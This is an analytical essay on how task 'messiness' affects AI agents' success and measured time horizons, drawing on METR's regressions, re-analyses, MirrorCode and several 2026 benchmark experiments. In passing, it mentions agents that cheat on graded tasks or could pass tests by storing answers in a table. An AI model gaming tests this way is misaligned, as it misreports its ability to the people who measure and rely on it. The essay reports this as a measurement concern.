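If training on checkable tasks matters most, the ratio should have grown since about 2024, when such training may have begun to speed up the trend. It should have grown most for work that is slow to check or whose quality people dispute, and less for tasks with a limited number of guesses or an odd technical constraint, which a program can still grade. METR found similar rates of improvement within its suite, but a program grades every task there, so the gap could still be widening elsewhere.

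If agents struggle mainly because they can't check their own work, giving them a good test should shrink the gap immediately, without new training. And if companies turn to messy work when it becomes profitable, the gap should close in some occupations well before others.

Early measurements could miss a real trend gap. Suppose agents fail on clean tasks only through slips in carrying out the work, and on messy tasks through both slips and errors of judgment, which are equally common at first. If slips become half as frequent every 4 months and errors of judgment every 12, Ord's model gives a clean horizon that is twice as long as the messy one at the start, 5 times as long after a year and 17 times as long after two years. The gap grows because slips, which cause half the failures on messy tasks at the start, almost disappear.

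Success rates can also suggest a trend gap where none exists. Suppose the messy horizon is always one-eighth of the clean horizon, success follows METR's curve with β = 0.6, and agents are tested on a fixed set of four-hour tasks. When the clean horizon is one hour, agents complete 23% of the clean tasks and 5% of the messy ones, a difference of 18 percentage points. When it reaches 11 hours, the rates are about 71% and 29%, a difference of 42 points. At 128 hours, they are 95% and 77%, and the difference is 18 points again. A researcher who looked only at success rates would see the gap widen and then narrow, even though the messy horizon stayed three doublings behind the clean one throughout.

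## Success on messier tasks within METR's benchmark

The gap in success rates between cleaner and messier tasks is easiest to measure within one benchmark, where the same agents attempt both under the same rules. METR measured it on HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks. After accounting for task length, agents' success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each additional messiness factor.

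METR's messier tasks also tend to be longer, so METR had to account for length. Otherwise, it would have attributed some failures to messiness when they were due to length.

### How the regression works

METR began with the curve it had already fitted to each agent, which gives a predicted chance of success for any task length. For example, if an agent has a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, like OpenAI's o3, and its curve has β = 0.6, its predicted chance of success on a task that takes people 70 minutes is about 60%.

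The next step compares this prediction with what the agent actually did:

excess success rate = observed success rate − predicted success rate

If the agent solves the task in three of six runs, the observed rate is 50% and the excess success rate is −10 points. A negative number means the task is harder for agents than expected for its length.

Finally, METR plotted the excess success rate of each task against its messiness score M and fitted a straight line:

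excess success rate = a + b × M

The slope b was −0.081, meaning that success was 8.1 percentage points lower for each added messiness factor. METR describes the straight line as an approximation that conveys the rough size of the effect.

The average success rates of agents in the paper on HCAST ranged from 23% for the original GPT-4 to 65% for o3. Agents built on models from before GPT-4 solved almost none of the tasks.

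The slope can be read in two ways because METR defines the excess success rate differently in two places. The caption of its plot uses the simple difference above, but an appendix that compares models with one another divides this difference by the predicted rate. If the slope came from the second definition, each factor would lower the success rate by 8.1% of the predicted rate, which is about 5 points when the prediction is 60%. A drop of 8 points is the more natural reading because the caption belongs to the plot that shows the regression.

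### Two tasks of equal length

Suppose two tasks both take people 70 minutes, and the agent's predicted success rate on each is 60%. One has a messiness score of 2 and the other a score of 6. The four extra factors should make the success rate on the second task lower than on the first by 4 × 8.1, or about 32 percentage points.

These estimates assume that agents succeed on a task of average messiness (3.2) exactly as often as its length predicts. The cleaner task is 1.2 factors below average, so its expected success rate is 60 + 9.7, or about 70%. The messier task is 2.8 factors above average, so its expected rate is 60 − 22.7, or about 37%.

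On a curve with β = 0.6, success falls from 70% to 37% when a task becomes almost five times as long. Four messiness factors therefore lower success about as much as making the task five times as long, and one factor lowers it about as much as making the task one and a half times as long. If this fivefold gap, a little over two doublings, stayed constant, agents would match their success on the cleaner task about 16 months later on the messier one at a seven-month doubling time, and about 8 months later at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

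By the same calculation, the six extra factors that separate the supplier import, with its score of 8, from the data-conversion task, with its score of 2, would be like making the job 12 times longer, on top of the extra hours the import takes anyway. But 8 is the highest score in METR's data, and the straight line soon stops making sense above that. A research paper with a score of 15 would be about 96 points below its predicted success rate, which would put the rate below zero for nearly any task of that length.

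### How much messiness explains

The regression has an R² of 0.251, equivalent to a correlation of −0.5, so differences in messiness account for about a quarter of the variation in excess success among tasks. If both quantities followed a bell curve, the messier of two tasks picked at random would have the lower excess success rate about two times in three. The score is therefore useful for describing a large group of tasks but predicts success on any single task poorly.

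Different models tend to have trouble with the same tasks. METR found an average correlation of 0.71 between the success rates of pairs of models, and 0.38 after adjusting for task length. Something other than length therefore makes certain tasks hard for many models. Candidates include messiness and unfamiliar subject matter. Mistakes in the human times could also produce part of the correlation, because METR compares every model with the same human time. If it records a four-hour task as a two-hour one, all the models will seem to do badly on it.

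The slope is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 97 HCAST tasks were all independent, a rough calculation from R² and the number of tasks would give a 95% interval of about 5 to 11 points per factor. But many of the tasks are variants of one another, and they belong to only 46 families. Treating each family as a single observation widens the interval to about 4 to 12 points, which still excludes zero.

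### What the regression leaves open

Even if the correlation between messiness and lower success is reliable, it may not be causal. METR didn't assign messiness factors to tasks at random, so messy tasks may differ from clean ones in other ways. For example, a task with an adversary or a limited number of guesses might also be less like the problems in models' training. The regression's estimate of the effect of messiness would then include the effect of unfamiliarity, and a company that removed one messiness factor from a job might not see an 8-point improvement.

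The slope is also an average over the mix of factors that happens to occur in HCAST. One factor might lower agents' success rate by 25 points while another has no effect. Because METR added the factors up before running the regression, the result doesn't show which ones matter.

The raters may also have influenced the result if they knew how agents had performed. METR wrote its shortest tasks before seeing any agent attempt them, but it describes no similar precaution for the messiness ratings. A rater who remembers agents repeatedly failing a task might be more likely to say it has hidden requirements.

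Another problem is that the human times come only from successful attempts. On METR's longer tasks, often more than half of the attempts failed, and METR suspects that the recorded lengths are too short. Longer tasks tend to be messier, so this error would mostly affect messy tasks. If a messy task is listed at two hours but should be listed at four, the predicted success rate can be up to 15 percentage points too high. In the regression, the gap between predicted and actual success would look like the effect of nearly two messiness factors.

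METR didn't design the study to answer questions this detailed. In notes on the limits of the time horizon, METR (2026) explains that making tasks and timing people on them was so expensive that the researchers did only enough to establish the main trend, so the data are insufficient for some analyses of secondary questions and of subsets of the tasks.

### The link between length and difficulty

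METR's predictions assume that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen tested this by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. Each agent has its own α, which represents its ability, while β is the same for all agents. The function f converts human time into difficulty and can be any smooth curve that never goes down as tasks get longer. METR's assumption is the special case where f is a straight line. The f that best fitted the data is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, as described earlier.

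A flexible curve can fit noise, so the two statisticians tested it on held-out tasks. They divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, although much of the improvement came from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Letting difficulty depart from human time moved the horizons of some of these agents outside their confidence intervals. METR (2026), in a research note on its modelling choices, had thought this fairly unlikely.

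Several agents in the messiness paper are in this range. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and a late-2023 version of GPT-4 had time horizons of 6 to 9 minutes.

The flat stretch could distort the excess success rate. For an agent with an eight-minute horizon and β = 0.6, METR's curve predicts a success rate of 77% on two-minute tasks and 24% on 30-minute tasks. If these tasks are in fact equally hard and the agent solves half of each, the short tasks get an excess success rate of −27 points and the longer ones get +26, even if they are all equally messy. The difference of 53 points is as large as the effect of six or seven messiness factors.

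Within this range, the distortion probably leads METR to underestimate the effect of messiness. Short tasks are rarely messy, so the error makes clean tasks look harder than expected and messier ones look easier. Each messiness factor could then lower success by more than 8 points. Among longer tasks the bias could go either way, and only a new regression with the flexible curve would show the overall effect.

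Fithian and Nguyen don't reject human completion time as a measure of difficulty. It predicts difficulty well across the suite, and the curve and the straight line give nearly the same results for the strongest agents. However, 29% of the task lengths are experts' estimates because METR had no usable human timings for those tasks.

They also found that agents get very consistent results on repeated runs of the same task. If runs were independent and length alone determined the chance of success, an agent would get the same result on every run of a task in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. Tasks of the same length must therefore differ in ways that strongly affect whether a particular agent succeeds.

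The more detailed of their two models gives each task its own difficulty, made up of a part predicted by its length, a part shared with its task family, and a remainder. Adding the messiness score to this model as a second predictor would be a better test than METR's regression, because it would use the improved curve and would not count closely related tasks as separate evidence.

### A re-analysis with other factors and newer models

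The 2026 re-analysis cited earlier for its definitions was another attempt to explain why some tasks are harder than their length suggests, and it found almost nothing. An AI model rated METR's tasks on about 25 factors. The aim was to explain the "capabilities spike", the observation that agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than on others.

The rater was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For each HCAST and RE-Bench task, the author placed it in the task's environment with the same tools that an agent would have. GPT-5.4 explored the files and then rated the task, mostly with yes-or-no labels and a short explanation of each. The factors included:

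- whether the agent can check its exact score cheaply and as often as it likes
- whether it can recover easily from any mistake
- whether it can solve the task by combining approaches it already knows
- whether the task resembles those on which AI companies train their models
- whether the work splits into parts that each take less than 5% of the total time

Some factors combined others. One was adapted from Greenblatt's description of the tasks that agents do best. A task had this factor if the agent could easily check its progress and no new ideas were needed, whether or not the task involved software.

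The outcome measure was similar to METR's excess success rate. For each task, the author calculated the gap between an agent's success rate and the rate predicted from the task's length, then averaged it over four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6). For each factor, the author then measured its correlation with the gap, the difference in the average gap between tasks with and without the factor, and how well the factor predicted whether a task would be harder or easier than expected.

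The three factors named as most promising before the full analysis all had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect went in the wrong direction. Among the other factors, only whether known approaches can solve the task had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and it barely reached significance on one of the three tests.

The author still believes that the spike is real, even within METR's suite, and suspects that the method and data hid it. All the tasks are software tasks that a program can grade, so they may be too similar for the differences to show. The author checked only some of GPT-5.4's ratings, and GPT-5.4 didn't see model solutions, which might have helped it judge how much new thinking a task required. METR scores a run as zero if the agent cheats, even though the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. Some tasks also depend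 on websites that have changed since people were timed on them. Several causes may also interact in ways that no single label captures.

From reading agents' transcripts, the author guesses that two properties matter most. Agents do well when a task is close to what they were trained on, and when they can improve a solution in small steps while watching the score rise. Both patterns fit with agents being weak at coming up with new approaches. The re-analysis provides little support for this guess.

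### Comparing the two results

The re-analysis seems to contradict METR's regression, but the two differ in almost every respect.

| | METR's regression | Re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | 16, chosen as typical of real work and hard for agents | About 25, chosen as possible causes of uneven ability |
| Raters | Two contractors and a researcher | GPT-5.4 |
| Agents | Models released up to early 2025 | Four models from late 2025 and early 2026 |
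| Test | All factors added into one score | Factors tested one at a time, some of them combinations |
| Result | About 8 points less success per factor | Almost no detectable effects |

Adding up the factors probably makes the most difference. Suppose METR's 16 factors are independent, each is present in a fifth of the tasks, and each lowers agents' success by the same 8.1 points. The average score is then 3.2, as in METR's data. Together the factors explain 25% of the variation in excess success, so each explains about 1.6%, a correlation of roughly 0.13.

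An effect this small is very hard to detect. METR's enlarged suite has about 160 tasks once the single-step ones are removed, and in a sample that size, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15. Because the re-analysis tested so many factors, a correlation had to reach about 0.23 to be significant under the strictest standard. Even if METR's result were exactly right, the re-analysis would have missed any given factor about nine times out of ten.

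The effect of messiness is even harder to detect in newer models, which fail too few of the shorter tasks to show much about what makes those tasks difficult. With a 12-hour horizon and β = 0.6, Claude Opus 4.6 should solve about 90% of one-hour tasks. A factor that lowers an agent's success rate by 8 percentage points when the rate is near 50% lowers it by only about 3 points when the rate is near 90%, because the curve is flatter there.

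The two lists of factors also overlap only partly. Both cover how easily work can be checked, recovery from mistakes and novelty. But changing environments, adversaries and unstated scoring rules, which are central to METR's idea of messiness, have no direct counterpart among the 25 factors. Because of this gap, the null result doesn't show that messiness has stopped hurting agents, though it weakens the case for any single property, such as ease of checking, as the main explanation for agents' uneven results within METR's suite.

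### MirrorCode: long tasks with an exact specification

The effect of easy checking may be clearer on tasks cleaner than any in the suite. MirrorCode is a benchmark of long programming tasks that METR funded and developed with the research group Epoch AI, as Rein announced in *MirrorCode* (2026). An agent has to recreate an existing program in a different programming language without seeing its source code.

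The agent has to guess very little about what the new program should do. As Epoch AI explains, the original program, its documentation and a set of test examples together form a precise specification. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the agent succeeds only if the new version produces exactly the same output as the original on every one. The agent never sees about a third of the tests, so it can't pass by storing the right answers in a table instead of writing a working program.

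Agents have completed large projects under these conditions. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. This took 14 hours and cost $251, while Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. METR (2026) likewise concluded in a June progress report that current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

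Two weeks, the low end of the estimate, is about 80 working hours, while METR had put the slightly older Opus 4.6 at a horizon of about 12 hours on its main suite. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a single success doesn't establish a 50% horizon and Epoch AI estimated the human time instead of measuring it. A toolkit with 40 commands is also fairly easy to divide into smaller jobs. Still, 80 hours is almost seven times the horizon on the main suite.

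METR has suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode because its tasks have a precise specification that agents can check their work against, and because AI companies may already be training models on similar tasks. Epoch AI also cautions that a model may have seen the original program's code during training (data contamination).

Only the first of these reasons is about messiness, and the results so far can't separate it from the others. Tasks with exact specifications are easy to check, which also makes them attractive for training. Programs with good documentation and thorough tests are often popular open-source projects, whose code is likely to be in the training data. METR's regression has a similar problem, since the less messy HCAST tasks may also most resemble training problems. If so, part of the 8-point drop per factor reflects what AI companies chose to train on, and the drop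 could shrink if they trained on messier work.

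## Rates of improvement on cleaner and messier tasks

Agents' success rate drops with each additional messiness factor. To see whether agents also improve more slowly on messier tasks, Kwa and colleagues divided their tasks into a less messy and a messier group and tracked agents' success on each over time. Success rose at similar rates in both groups.

### How METR split the tasks

The comparison covers the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, a little over 100 in all. Witkin describes the two groups as the messiest 50% and the least messy 50%. Since the average messiness score was 3.2, a task with four or more messiness factors probably fell into the messier half.

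METR also separated tasks that take people less than an hour from longer ones. This removes the most obvious effect of length from the comparison, although the messier tasks within each group are probably still somewhat longer. METR gave each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n so that near-duplicates would not dominate.

The agents range from the original GPT-4 (2023) to o3 (2025). Earlier models can't contribute to a trend because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 scored zero on every task in the messier half.

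Between January 2023 and May 2025, agents' success rates on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the cleaner and messier halves of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau or of much slower progress on the messier tasks. But they don't rule out that agents are improving meaningfully more slowly on the work that would have to be automated to replace software engineers.

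Agents did much worse on the messier half of the tasks throughout. According to Witkin, no model succeeded on more than 30% of those tasks. This is compatible with a 40-point rise on the short tasks, because the messier half contains many long tasks that agents rarely solved.

### How different the two trends could be

Across tasks of all lengths, the cleaner half probably gained more percentage points than the messier half. Average success on HCAST and RE-Bench rose from about 21% with the original GPT-4 to 54% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gain of about 33 points. Without METR's weights, the gains of two equal halves must add up to about 66 points. If the messier half never passed 30%, it gained at most 30 points, so the cleaner half gained at least about 36.

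However, METR's curve uses the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), and by that measure the comparison could go either way. Suppose the success rate rose from 5% to 30% on the messier half of the tasks and from 38% to 79% on the cleaner half. The odds would have grown eightfold on the messier tasks and sixfold on the cleaner ones. If the starting rates were instead 10% and 33%, the odds would have grown only fourfold on the messier tasks and almost eightfold on the cleaner ones. The 5-point difference in each starting rate is two or three tasks out of about 50.

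Chance could also hide a large difference in trends on short tasks. As a rough calculation, suppose each half has 20 unrelated groups of tasks under an hour, which is generous because HCAST has only 46 families in total. Suppose also that the gain from the oldest agent to the newest varies between groups with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is plausible because agents tend to solve a given task almost always or almost never. The average gain in each half then has a standard error of 40/√20, or about 9 points, and the difference between the two gains has a 95% margin of about 25 points. True gains of 52 points on cleaner tasks and 27 on messier ones could both have been measured as 40.

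The time horizon on HCAST and RE-Bench doubled every 172 days, or about five times in those 28 months. Each doubling came with a gain of about 8 points. At that rate, gains of 52 and 27 points would mean doubling times of about 4 months on cleaner tasks and 8 months on messier ones, enough to widen the gap sixfold in two years. The data are equally consistent with agents improving twice as fast on the messier tasks.

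The longer tasks provide even less evidence. The suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, so splitting them by messiness would leave about seven in each half. Many agents also failed nearly all the hardest tasks, and a score of zero doesn't show how close an agent came to succeeding.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different trend models to METR's data from the full task suite. The models fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. Half the tasks and about a dozen agents are therefore too little data to settle whether agents improve at different rates on cleaner and messier tasks.

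### Is the messier half messy?

Critics also object that METR compared clean tasks with slightly less clean ones. Adam Scholl, whose 2025 essay disputes what METR's chart can predict, called METR's tests against real work "quite narrow external validity checks". Scholl questions whether the benchmark can predict when AI will gain abilities that transform the world, such as inventing new science. A similar rate of improvement on two sets of software tasks that a program can grade is little evidence about that.

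Another reader in the same discussion considered METR's results very weak evidence that benchmarks seriously mislead, because METR didn't have very messy tasks. For the same reason, the results are weak evidence that benchmarks don't mislead. A third participant defended the forecast, arguing that if the trends are similar, messiness should affect how well agents do at a given time but not how fast they improve.

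That defence holds for the range of messiness METR tested, but a small effect within that range could become large outside it. Suppose each messiness factor lengthens the doubling time by 5%, and the cleaner and messier halves of the tasks have average scores of 2 and 4.5. The doubling time would be only 13% longer on the messier half, far too little for METR to detect. A research paper with a score of 12 has ten more factors than the average clean task, so its doubling time would be 63% longer. If the time horizon doubled every 4 months on clean tasks, it would double every 6.5 months on such papers, and the ratio between the two horizons would grow about fivefold in two years.

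Witkin's proposal that METR use results from the messier half of its tasks as its headline is a weaker objection to the trend. A chart of those results would show much lower success, but if METR is right about the rates of improvement, success would rise about as quickly.

Witkin also argues that the tasks may have leaked into models' training data. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Models that had memorised solutions would seem to improve faster than they did. Memorisation could hide a difference in the rate of improvement between the two halves if it helped more on the messier half, or create a false one if it helped more on the cleaner half. Nobody has published a count of public solutions in each half.

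METR didn't comment on Witkin's arguments before the magazine Transformer published them. In its notes on the limits of the time horizon, METR concedes several of the same points but defends the long-run slope as the paper's most important result.

### Errors in the human times

Witkin's other argument is about the slope. Errors in the human times leave the doubling time unchanged only if the times are off by the same factor for short and long tasks. Witkin suspects that people with the right expertise would save much more time on long tasks than on short ones.

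Suppose METR lists one task at 2 minutes and another at 8 hours. The second is 240 times as long, a difference of 7.9 doublings. If an expert would need 2 minutes for the first but only 2 hours for the second, the difference is 5.9 doublings. Agents that progressed from the first task to the second would then have made fewer doublings in the same number of months, so a doubling time of seven months based on METR's listed times would become 9.4 months.

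METR's limited data suggest the opposite. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real bug reports. On tasks in the shortest category, the contractors took 33 minutes on average, compared with an estimated 4 minutes or so for an engineer who knew the code. On tasks in the one-to-four-hour category, they took 132 minutes, close to the estimate of 120. On METR's own code, contractors took 14 to 18 times as long as maintainers on five-minute fixes, but only about 5.5 times as long on a 20-minute fix. Familiarity with the code seems to save proportionally more time on short tasks. If so, measuring tasks by how long they take people who know the code would show agents' horizons growing faster than METR found.

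On SWE-bench Verified, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The SWE-bench task lengths were based on estimates of how long engineers who knew the code would take, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the short doubling time comes partly from underestimates for the easiest tasks. The bug reports come from real projects, but the benchmark's makers kept only those that were well specified and that a program could check, so the fast growth is not evidence about messy work.

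ErnestScribbler's robustness check from November 2026 tested the human times more systematically. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, but ErnestScribbler accounted for the uncertainty from failed human attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks that no person had completed, and carried it through to the horizons and the trend. This widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%, and counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10%.

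This is good evidence that noisy timing didn't produce METR's trend, but it doesn't show whether agents improve as fast on messy work. The check used the same tasks, so its result would have been the same even if agents had made no progress on work outside the suite. A stable doubling time for all the tasks combined also doesn't show that the doubling times for the cleaner and messier halves are equally stable. People probably fail more often on long, messy tasks, so counting failed attempts could increase the estimated length of those tasks most. Agents would then be expected to fail more often on them because of their length, so the performance gap between cleaner and messier tasks of similar length would look smaller.

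ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people did the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with those for the easy ones, and the true time horizon has grown faster than METR reports.

The choice of tasks may affect the measured trend more than the accuracy of METR's human completion times does. When METR enlarged its task suite, it noted in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". A suite with many more messy tasks could therefore produce a different doubling time, even if the human times were perfectly accurate.

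### The comparison of domains

A broader METR study from July 2025, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, science questions and computer use.

METR ran almost no new tests for this comparison. It took published scores and worked backwards to the horizons that would produce them. For benchmarks that report only an overall score s, it looked for the horizon h that satisfies

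s = average over tasks of σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is each task's estimated human time. A single score can't determine both h and β, so METR set β to 0.6, its typical value on METR's own tasks.

In mathematics, science questions and software, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On two computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were about 50 times shorter but doubling at a similar pace, which put computer use about two years behind. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months if each doubling takes four months.

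A reader replying to Witkin cited this study as evidence against the prediction that exponential growth would be limited to software. The study does show that agents can perform much worse on one kind of task than another while improving at the same or nearly the same rate on both. METR still reported a gap in performance of about this size in early 2026. If the two-year lag has held, agents operating a computer should reach a time horizon of about 100 minutes in spring 2027.

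The growth rate for computer use is uncertain, however, because METR had no results for individual OSWorld tasks and couldn't check whether a β of 0.6 was right. If β is 0.3, meaning that success on OSWorld falls half as steeply with task length, the same rise in the score represents about twice as many doublings, and the true doubling time is half as long. If β is 1.2, the doubling time is twice as long, and computer use has been falling further behind.

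A different domain is also only a partial stand-in for messiness. A typical computer-use task has clear instructions and a result that a program can check, so it could easily score lower on METR's 16 messiness factors than the supplier import. OSWorld attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Better vision and control could fix those errors without making an agent better at handling contradictory requests or finding the colleague who knows why the old script skipped some orders.

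Self-driving, the domain that most resembles messy work, improved much more slowly. A car shares the road with other drivers, conditions change constantly, and some mistakes can't be undone. METR estimated that Tesla's self-driving system improved at only about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, the gap between it and a domain that doubles every four months would grow 28-fold in two years. Self-driving was also the only domain for which METR didn't use a benchmark.

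This is suggestive, but messiness isn't the obvious cause, because a self-driving car differs from an office agent in many other ways. The software has to run on the computer in the car, and driving demands very high reliability. The estimate also covers only one company's system, and METR used an entirely different method to produce it. METR concluded that it didn't know how large the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was, or whether it was a constant factor or a difference in growth rates.

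### Newer evidence

The main reason to expect faster improvement on cleaner tasks than on messier ones is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. This kind of training became prominent with OpenAI's o1 models in September 2024. Only the last eight of the 28 months in METR's split by messiness come after that date, so the data may end too early to show a gap.

Suppose that from then on, horizons doubled every 3.5 months on clean tasks but still every 7 months on messy ones. By May 2025, clean tasks would have gained 1.1 extra doublings, equivalent to about 9 percentage points of success by the conversion above. That difference would probably not have shown up in METR's comparison. By November 2026, clean tasks would have gained 3.7 extra doublings, and the ratio of clean to messy horizons would be 13 times what it was at the start.

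Later results are consistent with such a split without proving it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models attempt without external tools and that recent training has not focused on. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the new kind of model, so it could have missed a change. WeirdML is also scored automatically, so it tests unfamiliar work more than messy work. Epoch AI does warn that progress may have accelerated less where answers are hard to check.

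METR's November 2026 update added open-ended tasks that require judgment, and agents are improving on these too. In one task, models design AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR calls the evaluations from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

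These grades show progress but can't be compared with a doubling time, because moving from clearly below the bar to borderline above it might take one doubling of the horizon or five. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

METR could repeat its original split with newer agents, but a larger suite alone would help only a little. By March 2026, METR had about 230 tasks in about 80 families. Excluding single-step tasks, the suite had roughly 40% more families than the original comparison, which would reduce the sampling error by only about a sixth. The extra years of data would help more, because a real difference in growth rates produces a wider gap over time. But the newest agents solve most tasks under an hour, messy or not, so the comparison would depend on longer tasks, for which METR has few measured human times.

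## Experiments that change one feature of a task

METR's regression links messiness to lower success but doesn't show that messiness is the cause. An experiment can test whether it is by giving agents the same task with and without one messy feature. Researchers ran such experiments in 2026 on missing feedback, scattered information, vague requests, faulty tools and deadlines. All of them lowered agents' success, but by very different amounts.

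### Feedback withheld

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested what happens when nobody tells a coding agent that its work is wrong. They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request. The agent can write and run its own tests, but it never sees the results of the hidden tests that check its code after every request.

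Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed 51% of the chains on average. A chain counted as complete if the final code passed every hidden test. In a second version, an agent that failed a request was told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the code. Average completion rose to 59%. The gains for individual agents ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points, and three of them could have been due to chance.

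The message matters because agents rarely discover old mistakes on their own. With the message, they repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests during the next request, compared with 8% to 30% without it. In one chain, Claude Fable 5 correctly wrote code that produced a format without a colon. Two requests later, in a new conversation, it found two old tests that still expected the colon. It mistook the missing colon for a bug and put it back, which broke its own earlier work. An agent could easily make the same mistake on the supplier import, where two examples contradict each other.

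Cuadron and Gupta also tested more detailed messages and less reliable ones. GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its failures after the bare message and 46% when the message named the failing tests. On a subset of 100 chains, GPT-5.6 completed 44% without feedback and 60% with perfectly reliable feedback. It completed 58% when the message also followed one in ten correct submissions, and 47% when it followed half of them.

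An outside check helped at once, which supports the idea that agents struggle partly because they can't check their own work. But more than half of GPT-5.6's failures remained after the repair, even when the message named the failing tests, so checking is only part of the problem. Review by another agent is a poor substitute for real tests. When Cuadron and Gupta asked the ten models whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time.

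GPT-6 Astra gained about as much from feedback as the older GPT-5.6, so newer models don't clearly depend on it less. Both were tested in a variant with one continuous conversation per chain, where every request had to pass before the next one. The feedback message raised completion from 43.9% to 59.3% for GPT-5.6 (15 points) and from 52.1% to 68.2% for GPT-6 Astra (16 points).

Whether the newer Claude model is less affected by an earlier failure depends on the measure. When one earlier request was still failing, Opus 4.8 succeeded on the next request 84.2% of the time instead of 90.7%. For Opus 5.5, released four months later, the rate was 93.6% instead of 96.5%. The loss shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 2.9, but the odds of failure nearly doubled for both models. These comparisons are not controlled, because requests that follow a failure also tend to be harder.

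Agents in these experiments could still run their code. *CheckerBench* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which agents wrote programs that scan code for bugs but couldn't see the output from building and running them. Pass rates were substantially lower, and 16 of 64 alerts from the finished programs were false, compared with 2 of 78 when agents could see the output. The two sets of runs also differed in date and technical settings, so the missing output may not explain the whole difference.

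### Information scattered among other files

A benchmark task usually comes with the files it requires and few others. *WorkWorlds* (2026) measured how much this helps agents. Hua and Lian reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's records, and two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events there, such as auditing a change at a supplier. In the clean version, the agent received about nine files that an expert had picked for the task. In the messy version, it received every file the employee doing the job could see, up to 775.

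Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol made 192 runs in total. Across 72 criteria for a good result, they met 76.7% with the selected files and 68.0% with all the files. The difference is 8.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 15.6. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks.

Failed searches explain the entire difference between the two versions. Agents read the necessary evidence for 90% of the criteria in the clean version and 73% in the messy one. When they found it, they met 83% of the criteria in the clean version and 84% in the messy one, so the extra files did not hurt agents that found the right ones. Opus 5 lost 6 points, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 7, and Grok 4.6 lost 13. The three models come from different companies, so their results don't show whether newer models lose less.

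On one task, agents scored 13 points higher with all the files than with the experts' selection. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts had left out related records that helped make sense of the evidence. Tidying up a task can therefore remove useful information as well as obstacles.

METR's yes-or-no label for information seeking could easily miss this difference, because an agent has to look for information in both versions.

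### Details missing from the request

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real requests to coding agents with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, users stated little more than the problem, as in "the server crashes on empty input, fix it". Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were this sparse.

The researchers then shortened the descriptions of 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests but kept the code and hidden tests the same. The average success rate of seven models fell from 46.8% to 40.4%. The drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 points for new features.

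Four of the models also attempted versions that lacked particular kinds of detail. Leaving out the desired behaviour lowered success on bug fixes by 8 points on average. Leaving out the steps for reproducing the bug or information about the user's system made no consistent difference, and neither did casual wording. The sales team's message that orders "look wrong" would therefore cause trouble because it lacks a description of a correct order, not because it is informal.

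Stronger models lost more points, but every model lost a similar share of its original score, between 10% and 16%. Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models available or successive releases of one model, so their results don't show a trend. The agents could not ask the user what was missing.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed one or two details from tasks in three benchmarks, producing 285 vague variants. It tested five models with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. A task counted as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded. The table shows two models' results on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that requires agents to combine several software tools.

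| Model | Full request | Details missing | Details missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |

Task selection inflates the drop from the first column to the second. Pu and colleagues included only tasks that these two models and a third had already solved, which guaranteed the starting score of 100%. They also chose half of the vague variants because agents had failed them every time in trials. The improvement when agents could ask questions is more informative, since agents attempted the same variants with and without the tool for asking. Both models regained a little over half of what they had lost.

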